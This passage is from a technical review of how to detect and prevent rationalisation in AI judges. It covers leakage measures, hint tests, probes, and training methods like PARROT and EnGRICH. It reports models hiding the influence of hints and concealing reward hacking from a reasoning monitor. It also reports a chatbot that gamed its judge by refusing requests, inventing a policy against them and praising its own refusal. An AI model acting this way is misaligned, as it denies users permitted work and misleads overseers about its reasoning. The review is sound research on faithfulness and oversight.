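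That figure measures label leakage only crudely, because a sound argument also reveals its conclusion. "17 × 4 is 68, and 340 plus 68 is 408" reveals the answer by giving the evidence for it, yet the program would count it the same as an empty template. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 97% of the e-SNLI explanations leaked the label, as did about 85% of a set of human explanations for common-sense questions. They don't consider an explanation bad just because it leaks. Camburu and colleagues had no explanations from workers who hadn't seen the label, so their figure can't show how much of the leakage came from seeing it.

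### Scoring what remains

Later measures try to discount the leak and score what is left. They build on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. Let c(x, z) be 1 if an observer who sees the material x and the justification z predicts the verdict correctly, and 0 otherwise. Let c(x) and c(z) be the same for an observer who sees only the material or only the justification. The plain measure is

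gain = average of [c(x, z) − c(x)]

Hase and colleagues used a small language model as the observer. To control for leakage, they split the examples by whether the justification alone gave away the verdict, and gave both groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × [average gain where c(z) = 1 + average gain where c(z) = 0]

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and an observer who sees only the answers predicts 60 of its verdicts. If every justification reads "Answer A is better" or "Answer B is better", the observer predicts all 100 after reading the justifications. The plain gain is 0.40, the highest possible, even though the justifications contain no reasons. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is undefined here because every justification leaks the verdict, leaving the non-leaking group empty.

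Now suppose that ten of the justifications read "The better answer is clearer", which doesn't name either answer. The observer predicts six of those ten verdicts with or without the justification, so the gain in that group is 0. In the other 90, the observer's correct predictions rise from 54 to 90, a gain of 0.40. The plain gain over all 100 is 0.36, and LAS is ½ × (0.40 + 0) = 0.20. The adjustment lowers the score but still gives credit for justifications that only state the verdict.

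Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each justification with an empty one. They turn the material and the label into a single statement b, such as "Answer A is the better product of 17 and 24", and calculate

REV = log g(y | z, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g and g′ are trained models that give the probability of the label y, one with the justification and one without. A positive score means the justification adds support for the label, zero means it adds nothing to b, and a negative score means it doesn't support the label.

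REV works poorly when the empty statement already reveals the label, as it does in a choice between A and B. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.99, no justification can score above log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, so a careful derivation and a bare restatement would both score close to zero.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead train the observer to ignore the words that leak. A very simple model first learns to predict the label from the justifications, and the words it relies on most are treated as leaks, since such a model can hardly follow an argument. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. The observer then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that differs between them. The score is

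RORA = average of [log p(y | x, z) − log p₀(y | x)]

where p is the trained observer and p₀ is a model that sees only the material.

Suppose p₀ gives the label "A" a probability of 0.6 for 17 × 24. An ordinary observer that reads "Answer A is better" might raise this to 0.99, a gain of log₂(0.99/0.6), or 0.72 bits. Reading only "340 plus 68 is 408" might raise it to 0.95, a gain of 0.66 bits, so the bare verdict scores higher than the arithmetic. An observer that ignores the leaking words stays at 0.6 after reading "Answer A is better", so the verdict scores 0, while the arithmetic still scores 0.66 bits.

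Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The table gives their scores for explanations of yes-or-no questions. Each column uses a different scale, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Explanation | Plain gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
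| The question reworded as a statement | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives both sets of facts higher scores than both kinds of restatement. Its scores for individual explanations correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. REV did better on common-sense questions whose answer options change from question to question, but a judge that always chooses between A and B is closer to the yes-or-no case.

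A low RORA score shows that a text contains little reason for the verdict beyond the verdict itself, although the judge may have had a good reason and not written it down. A high score shows that something in the text points to the verdict, but that statement may be false. For example, "340 plus 68 is 418" points to answer B, even though the correct sum is 408. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't check facts.

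These scores also can't identify label-conditioned text. Hase and colleagues compared systems that saw an answer before writing their explanations with systems that saw only the question. The systems that saw an answer had higher LAS in all four comparisons. For one pair of systems, the scores were 6.74 against 0.55 on sentence pairs and 10.32 against 3.76 on common-sense questions. This makes sense because a writer who knows which answer to support can choose material that points to it.

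Human raters are no more reliable at detecting rationalisation. In the same study, crowdworkers rated leaking explanations of sentence pairs 3.21 out of 5 on average and non-leaking ones 3.02. The difference is small, but leakage predicted the ratings better than any other measure tested.

### Changing the input

A tester who can run the model can check whether its explanations predict its behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave AI observers a question, a model's answer and an altered question, such as one about a sports car instead of a car. The observers predicted the model's answer to the altered question, first without an explanation and then with one.

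Explanations improved the observer's accuracy by about the same amount whether the model wrote them before or after answering. A weaker observer's accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 31.5 points with explanations written after the answer. For a stronger observer, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. An explanation written afterwards can evidently convey the model's beliefs, so a judge could pass this test even if its justifications played no part in its verdicts.

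Contradictions between a model's justifications are stronger evidence of rationalisation. Cox and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question and wrote reasoning to justify that answer. The equivalent test for a judge is to swap the order of two answers. If the judge prefers whichever comes first and says each time that it is of higher quality, at least one of its justifications must be wrong. This test needs no planted cue, but it can't show which justification is wrong or what caused the preference.

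Hint tests identify a cause, because the tester supplies it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran influential early hint tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then leaned towards "(A)" on new questions, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the pattern.

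A well-designed hint test has two stages. The model first answers each question without a hint, and then answers it again with a hint that points to another option. If it switches to the hinted option, the tester counts the case as influenced. Only then does the tester read the reasoning, and only for the influenced cases:

acknowledgement rate = influenced cases that credit the hint / all influenced cases

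The order matters because a model that ignored a hint has no influence to disclose. *The Silent Judge* calculated its rates over all justifications, including those where the hint had no effect, which made its intermediate rates hard to interpret.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so counting every switch to the hinted option as influenced by the hint understates how often the reasoning credits it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions with four options, a model switches from its original answer to the hinted option 150 times and to one of the two remaining options 40 times. If those 40 switches are random, about 20 of the 150 probably are too, which leaves about 130 influenced cases. If the reasoning credits the hint in 52 cases, the corrected rate is 52/130, or 40%, rather than 52/150, or 35%.

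Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this approach to models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed the hint.

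Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, all released by early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and there were six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer in the metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, roughly 29% of the runs that contained one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by kind of hint, and was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to the user's opinion.

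The rise from 25% to 89.9% does not establish progress, because the models and the scoring both differ. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. It is often unclear whether a sentence such as "the user thinks it is C, but let me check" credits the hint or only mentions it.

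A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Final answers are also much shorter, so summarising may explain some of the gap. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer, such as a judge's justification, usually doesn't learn about the hint.

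If a hint changes the verdict but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful because it omits a cause of the verdict. The reasons given may still be sound, since a hint can prompt a model to look again and find a real mistake. If the reasoning does mention the hint, this shows only that the model disclosed that hint, not that it disclosed every influence. If the verdict doesn't change, the hint had no visible effect, but another cue might have. The label flips and reference swaps in earlier sections have the same limits.

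Correct labels are especially hard to test this way. If a judge reaches the labelled verdict in 90 of 100 cases without seeing the label, showing it the correct label can change at most ten verdicts. In the other 90, the judge might examine the answers as before or copy the label, and its verdict would be the same either way. Wrong labels change more verdicts, but they also conflict with the evidence, which may make a model more likely to mention them. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If judges behave similarly, tests with wrong labels will overstate how often they admit to using correct ones.

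### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's activations can help detect rationalisation when the verdict doesn't change. One method is to draw an attribution graph. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute made of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and trace which features contributed to each piece of the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a model rationalising in this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed.

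The researchers also gave Claude a version with the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. Claude again wrote 0.8, but this time the graph showed that the number came from the square root. Claude had calculated this intermediate value in one solution and made it up in the other, and a reader could not reliably have told which was which from the text.

This is the most direct evidence of rationalisation these tests can give, because it shows which way the dependence ran. It is also hard to obtain. The graph describes the substitute, not the model itself, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a graph contains no backward path, the method may have missed one.

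Probes are cheaper and work on many examples at once. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and the one that Cox and colleagues used to predict answers before any reasoning takes one subtraction to build. They ran 500 yes-or-no questions through a model and recorded its activations just before it began to reason. They then calculated

w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers

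For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activation h pointed in the direction w. This measurement alone produced the high scores mentioned earlier, including 0.988 to 1.000 for spotting anachronisms and 0.808 to 0.961 for judging whether sentences about sport were plausible.

Even if a probe can predict the verdict before the judge starts reasoning, this does not prove that the reasoning is a rationalisation, because the probe may be detecting something about the question rather than a decision. For example, if a judge picks the longer answer in 90% of its verdicts, a probe that detects only which answer is longer would predict 90% of them correctly, even if the judge decides each case later by reading carefully. Cox and colleagues make a related point about their own probes, which seem to detect general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer.

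Even when a judge does decide early, its decision may be sound or still open to change. A probe that predicts 90% of the verdicts doesn't show whether the reasoning would have corrected a wrong early decision.

Researchers therefore also have to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues first replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where 52% changed. Most of the answers therefore didn't need the written reasoning, although it may still influence them when it is there.

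They then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every step of the writing:

new h = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large disturbance can disrupt a model enough to change its answer, so Cox and colleagues compared pushes along w with pushes of equal size in a random direction at right angles to w. The random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if a model were picking between two options at random. Pushes along w changed more answers in every combination, and the gap was widest in the two largest models.

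The steering shows that w affects the answer, but not that it does so through an early decision. The steering continued while the models wrote their final answers, so it may have directly influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Some of the steered models wrote sound premises and then drew the opposite conclusion, which fits either explanation.

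Cox and colleagues' results also depend on the model. When they tested one trained to reason at length, the probe had some success in predicting its answers, but steering rarely changed them. Perhaps the model's written reasoning had more influence on its answers, or perhaps the steering method was too weak to change them.

To show that a judge rationalises, a tester would need several of these results together. The probe would have to predict the verdict early, and the verdict would have to stay the same both when the justification is removed and when the evidence it cites is changed. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since a more complex classifier might have found the verdict.

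### When models learn not to mention it

Tests that count admissions can also fail because training can remove the admissions and leave the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google looked for reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, in a small training run that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

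During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking much less.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were mentioned and 11 were not. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, those 100 became 126 by the end, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. The model may have begun to describe its shortcuts in milder words, which a search for hacking terms would miss.

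Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure was the cause. But models can also leave out such mentions without that pressure. According to Young's summary of the Anthropic research, models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

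Developers training AI judges may remove the signs of rationalisation that testers look for. Goncharov and colleagues told their teacher model never to hint that it had been given the answer, and the reviewing model in *RexDrug* rejected reasoning that cited the label. A search of the resulting training text will find few mentions of the label, whether or not the label determined the reasoning, and a student model trained on that text may mention the label just as rarely.

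The first stage of a hint test still works here, because it compares verdicts and doesn't depend on what the model admits. If a judge has learned never to mention a source name, the test can still detect the name's influence by checking whether verdicts change when the name does. The second stage is informative only if training hasn't rewarded or punished what the model writes about the hint. A low acknowledgement rate still shows that the justifications leave something out, but without a separate measure of influence, a low number of mentions is no evidence that the judge has stopped relying on the hint.

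## Can labels be used without teaching a judge to rationalise?

Rationalisation is hard to find in a finished judge, so developers would do better to keep it out of the training. They need labels to know which verdicts are right, but they can either show the label to the writer of a justification or use it only to check what the writer produces.

The strongest case for showing it is PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization), the method with which Wang and colleagues trained RationalRewards in April 2026.

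### How PARROT works

Wang and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs of generated or edited images, each labelled with the image people preferred. Their teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, received the request, the images and the label as a hint. It compared the images on up to four aspects, such as how closely they followed the request and whether they were physically plausible. For each aspect, it wrote a justification, scored both images from 1 to 4 and named a winner. It then wrote a summary.

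The researchers then filtered the texts by giving each one back to the teacher without the label and asking which image it favoured. They kept the roughly 72% of texts for which the answer matched the label. They then fine-tuned a student, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write these texts without being given the label.

They derive these steps from a single objective. Let x be the request and images, y the label and z the justification. The student should make the correct label probable, whatever justification it writes on the way:

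log P(y | x) = log Σ_z P(y, z | x)

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so they bring in the teacher's distribution q(z | x, y) by multiplying and dividing by it:

log P(y | x) = log Σ_z q(z | x, y) × [P(y, z | x) / q(z | x, y)]

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over the teacher's texts. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

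log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y, z | x) − log q(z | x, y)]

where E_q means the average over texts the teacher writes. The student writes z before y, so P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z). Substituting this gives the objective:

E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

Prompting the teacher with the label produces q. The first term is high when a justification makes the label easy to predict, and the filter raises it by discarding justifications that don't. The second term measures how far the justifications the teacher writes after seeing the label are from those the student writes without seeing it. With q fixed, ordinary fine-tuning lowers the second term by making the teacher's justifications more probable under the student.

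Parts of this idea are older. Zelikman and colleagues described showing the model the answer as a way to sample reasoning from P(z | x, y) instead of P(z | x). TRICE (2023), a method for training models to solve problems, also treated the reasoning as an unobserved variable to average over.

PARROT's filter selects texts for the first term only. It doesn't favour justifications that a student that can't see the label could plausibly have written, although the second term would reward them. As with any label hidden from the student, part of the gap between q and the student may remain however long the student trains.

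### What the filter lets through

A justification that only announces the winner passes the filter easily. It also satisfies the objective perfectly. Suppose the teacher writes "Image A is better" whenever the label is "A" and "Image B is better" whenever it is "B". A student can write each sentence as often as it believes the verdict and then give the matching verdict. The first term is then log 1, which is 0. The teacher puts all its probability on one sentence, so the second term is −log P(z | x), which here equals −log P(y | x). The objective comes to

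0 + log P(y | x) = log P(y | x)

This is the highest value the objective can reach for a student of that accuracy, so good reasons can raise it further only by making the student's verdicts more accurate.

PARROT's template requires reasons, but it also has the teacher name a winner for every aspect, so the filtering model can count the winners and ignore the reasons. A leakage measure such as RORA might detect some of these texts, because it scores a verdict without reasons low.

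The filter also checks less than the objective suggests. In the formula, x includes the images, but the prompt for this step contains only the user's request and the justification. Wang and colleagues say that the filter rejects hallucinations, such as a sunset that isn't in the image. Without the images, it can reject an invented detail only when that detail leads to the wrong verdict. An invented flaw in the losing image supports the right verdict and would pass. The 72% is therefore the share of justifications that clearly favour the labelled image, whether or not they describe the images correctly. When people checked image evidence for *Defake-o3*, they looked at the images and rejected a quarter of the proposed flaws.

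The teacher knew the label, so it is perhaps surprising that 28% of the texts failed. Some of the rejected texts were vague, and others favoured the wrong image despite the label. The prompt contains a request for a comparison, with the label near the end, but no instruction to defend that label. This may be a milder request than the one in Lee and colleagues' maths experiment, where the instruction to reason towards the answer did so much harm.

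RationalRewards has to score one image at a time when it serves as a reward for an image generator, so Wang and colleagues had the teacher rewrite each surviving comparison as separate assessments of the two images. The prompt included the comparison as a hint, with an instruction never to mention it. In these assessments, the score for each aspect comes before its justification, the reverse of the order that evidence locking enforces. Wang and colleagues argue that RationalRewards resists gaming because it has to reason before it scores. It does so when it compares images, but when it assesses a single image, the only written reasoning that could influence a score is the text about earlier aspects.

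### Where the gain came from

The table gives the percentage of comparisons on which each model agreed with people. Multimodal RewardBench 2 and GenAI-Bench each have one part for images generated from text and one for edited images.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, generated | RewardBench 2, edited | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generated | GenAI-Bench, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
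| Plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| PARROT | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

PARROT's judge beat plain distillation by 4.7 to 17.3 points and matched or beat a teacher four times its size. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev with the judge's scores also raised its result on a test of following requests from 61.0 to 70.3, compared with 66.5 when the teacher supplied the scores.

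Wang and colleagues conclude that structured rationalisation explains why their method beat plain distillation. They trained the distillation baseline by fine-tuning the same student on the same amount of the teacher's text, written without the label. They don't mention removing texts that reached the wrong verdict. The teacher agreed with people 64% to 76% of the time on these benchmarks. If it did about as well on the training pairs and they didn't filter its output, roughly a quarter to a third of the baseline's training verdicts were wrong. That could explain why the baseline did worse than the untrained model on the generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

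The labels probably helped, since a student that learns only from its teacher's own verdicts would struggle to surpass the teacher. But labels can help as a filter without appearing in a prompt. The missing comparison is a student that learns from justifications written without seeing the labels, then filtered by them. If the teacher agreed with two thirds of the labels, one blind attempt per pair would yield about 53,000 usable texts, close to the 57,600 that survived PARROT's filter. But the blind set would lack the hardest pairs and include some lucky guesses.

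The closest study to this comparison is older and concerns judges of text. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose between two answers. One version learned from judgments it had made without seeing the label, keeping only those that matched it. A second version also used the judgments that didn't match, as the rejected texts in direct preference optimisation. A third learned from explanations written in response to a prompt that named the better answer and asked why it was better.

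On new pairs from the same collection as the training data, the model trained to imitate correct blind judgments scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained model (67.8%). The model trained to contrast right and wrong blind judgments scored 73.9%, and the label-conditioned version matched it. On RewardBench, whose questions come from elsewhere, the contrasting version scored 81.9% and the untrained model 77.8%, while the label-conditioned version scored lower than both. The label-conditioned version also scored below the untrained model on RewardBench when it was trained on a second collection, made up of reasoning problems.

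Label-conditioned text beat filtered blind text on familiar cases but seems to have generalised badly. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the label-conditioned text differed too much from what the student would write itself. Another of their results supports this: a student trained entirely on GPT-4's judgments, selected for matching the label, scored only 70.5% on RewardBench. Seeing the label may therefore not have caused the poor generalisation. The label-conditioned student also appears to have trained at a learning rate 20 times higher, which could explain both the better fit and the worse generalisation.

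PARROT's judge did improve on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark built by another group. PARROT's filter and milder hint may have helped, but nobody has tested this. Even the missing comparison would show only which text produces better verdicts. A justification can let a reader predict the label without being faithful. PARROT does not test whether the scores RationalRewards gives depend on the flaws it describes.

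### Using the label only as a reward

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM finish their training with reinforcement learning, in which the label never appears in the prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge can do without any other training. Their labels were scores from 0 to 9 that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, had given to chatbot replies. If s is the label and ŝ the judge's score, the reward is

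r = −1 if the judge gives no valid score, and [81 − (ŝ − s)²]/81 otherwise

For a reply labelled 8, a score of 6 earns 0.95 and a score of 2 earns 0.56.

Some judges learned from this reward alone, while others imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before learning from it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 is chance agreement, the reward-only judges scored 85.1 with 4 billion parameters and 86.0 with 8 billion. The judges that started by imitating reasoning scored 85.9 and 89.3 at the same sizes.

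Reward-only training therefore lost between one and three points. The reasoning that closed this gap was written without seeing a label, since gpt-oss-120b worked out each score itself. Those scores were then used as the labels, so the reasoning always matched them. Developers who use human labels can't get such reasoning as easily.

The difference was much larger when Liu and colleagues used the judges to train chatbots. Chatbots trained by reward-only judges learned to get high scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Chatbots trained by the other judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, but one chatbot, based on Llama-3.1-8B, did so by cheating. It refused the request, invented a policy that banned the request, and added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. On a public benchmark of creative writing,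 GPT-4.1 preferred this chatbot's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

High agreement with the labels therefore didn't mean that the judges had good reasons for their scores. They had learned from ordinary replies, where sensible and poor reasons mostly led to the same score. The trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b, so imitating its blind reasoning didn't protect the judges from it.

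### Rewarding the reasons as well

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasons, so several methods from 2026 also reward the justification. Their developers tested all of them on judges.

*EnGRICH* uses human critiques for this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 60,000 labelled pairs of answers, of which 12,000 came with a critique written by a person. From these critiques they trained a helper model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It sees the two answers but not the label. Another helper compares the judge's critique with the list. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique scores

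q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The judge's reward is then

R = −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 + λq for a correct one

where λ sets how much the critique counts. For 17 × 24, the list might state that the product is 408, that B's 418 is wrong, and that neither answer shows any working. A critique that prefers A because B "makes a carrying error" would match two points and contradict the third, so q is 4/6, or 0.67. An accurate critique would score 1. A reward for the verdict alone would treat the two as equal.

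Sometimes all of the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, which leaves no correct attempt to compare them with. The judge then revises one of them after seeing which key points it missed or got wrong, and the revision replaces the original if it reaches the correct verdict. Li and colleagues withhold the label and don't say that the verdict was wrong, to keep the judge from simply switching. But a list of mistakes still suggests that something is wrong, and with only two options, switching from a wrong verdict always gives the correct one.

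The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Gemma scored about 2.2 points lower without the reward for critiques, and about one point lower without the revisions. The reward also improved the justifications. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the judge's main arguments with the human critic's. With the reward, 17.1% of correct verdicts came with a critique that largely failed to match the human's, compared with 25.8% without it.

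This is the clearest evidence that a training method can improve a judge's reasons along with its verdicts, but it doesn't show that the judge bases its verdicts on those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that training a model to match human explanations favours plausible text. A judge could learn to list the points that people would raise while deciding on other grounds.

Training still has to reward the correct verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turned human explanations into checklists and rewarded judges both for covering the items and for reaching the correct verdict. Both of its models improved by more than 7% on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges. Without the verdict reward, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

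Human critiques are expensive, and *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DECERT, that does not need them. DECERT assesses whether a justification is valid and whether it supports the verdict. When several judgments reach the same correct verdict, DECERT pairs a stronger justification with a weaker one and trains the judge to prefer the stronger. The resulting judges outperformed strong alternatives across two model families. However, an automated check like this depends on spotting false reasons, and Cai and colleagues found that AI judges of images often accept false reasons that sound plausible.

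### Showing the answer only after failure

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) still puts the label in a prompt, but only for tasks the model has failed without it. It trains models to match descriptions of security threats to entries in standard catalogues, for example by naming the type of weakness behind a software flaw. The model attempts each task eight times without the answer and learns from the rewards. If no attempt is fully correct, the task usually goes onto a list. Every ten training steps, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the listed tasks with their answers and writes four short rationales for each.

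The model learns from a rationale only if it ends on the correct answer, doesn't reveal that the writer had seen the answer, and is rated good by a small classifier. The model then trains on the best rationale that passes, paired with the original prompt, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate.

Minerva scored 4.3 points higher on average, over 12 benchmarks and four models, than the same reinforcement learning without the rationales. The gain ranged from 0.4 to 6.4 points. Minerva also beat a version of STaR on all four models, by 2.6 to 16.6 points. The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answer, because Minerva also adds training on the hardest tasks.

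Alam and colleagues didn't test judges, and there are reasons to doubt that their result would carry over. Their answers come from published catalogues, so a rationale can cite the definition of the right entry. Human preferences often have no definition to cite. The rule for spotting hard tasks would also behave differently. A model that finds the right catalogue entry one time in 20 fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, whereas a judge that guesses between two answers fails all eight only 0.4% of the time. The rule would therefore mostly select pairs on which the judge consistently disagrees with the label, including those with mistaken labels.

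Removing rationales that mention the answer also hides the label's influence on the writing without preventing it. Lee and colleagues instead told the writer to derive the answer first, which was at least an attempt to change how it reasons.

### Weakening the teacher's advantage

In self-distillation, where the teacher gives probabilities instead of finished text, researchers have tried to limit how strongly the hidden answer pulls on the student. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, blend the teacher's probabilities with the student's own:

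target(a) ∝ q(a | s, y)^(1−α) × p(a | s)^α

Here q is the teacher, p the student, a the next token and s the text so far. The weight α increases the more q and p disagree, on the assumption that strong disagreement comes from the hidden answer.

In the earlier example, the teacher writes "A contains an error" with probability 0.9 if the label is "B" and 0.1 if it is "A", while the student writes it with probability 0.5. If α is 0.5, the targets become 0.75 and 0.25. Their average is still 0.5, so the best student is the same as before and still makes the claim without evidence half the time. But the leftover loss falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits, so each training example pulls the student less strongly towards its own label, which may reduce memorisation. On science questions from four fields, DemoPSD did better than both ordinary self-distillation and reinforcement learning, by up to 4.2%.

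*MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) shows the teacher several copies of one worked solution, each with different parts hidden at random, and averages its predictions over the copies. The student follows this average less closely where the predictions differ too much for it to be reliable. On three maths competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% before training, 69.0% after plain self-distillation and 73.2% with MASS. The best alternative method reached 71.5%.

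Neither method has been tried on judges. Masking suits a long solution, because each masked copy still shows part of the reasoning. A judge's label is a single word, so it can only be shown or hidden whole. Masking could be more useful with a long human critique, which can be partly hidden.

### Costs

The methods differ in how much computing and human work they need.

| Method | Does the writer see the label? | What has to be right | Main extra cost | Tested on judges |
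|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARROT | Yes | The verdict implied by the text | One text and one check per pair, with 28% discarded | Yes, for images |
| Reward only | No | The verdict | Eight attempts per case | Yes |
| EnGRICH | No | The verdict and key points | 12,000 human critiques and two helper models | Yes |
| Minerva | After eight failures | The answer, with no leak and good quality | Four rationales per failed task | No |
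| DemoPSD | The teacher does | Nothing; disagreement sets the weight | A second set of predictions | No |
| MASS | The teacher sees parts of the solution | Nothing; reliability sets the weight | Several masked copies per attempt | No |

Training Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges for 100 steps of reinforcement learning took about 640 processor-hours (20 hours on 32 graphics processors), while one pass of imitation over the training data took about 80 processor-hours. EnGRICH's helper models require computation on top of reinforcement learning during training, but the finished judge runs without them at about the same speed as the others.
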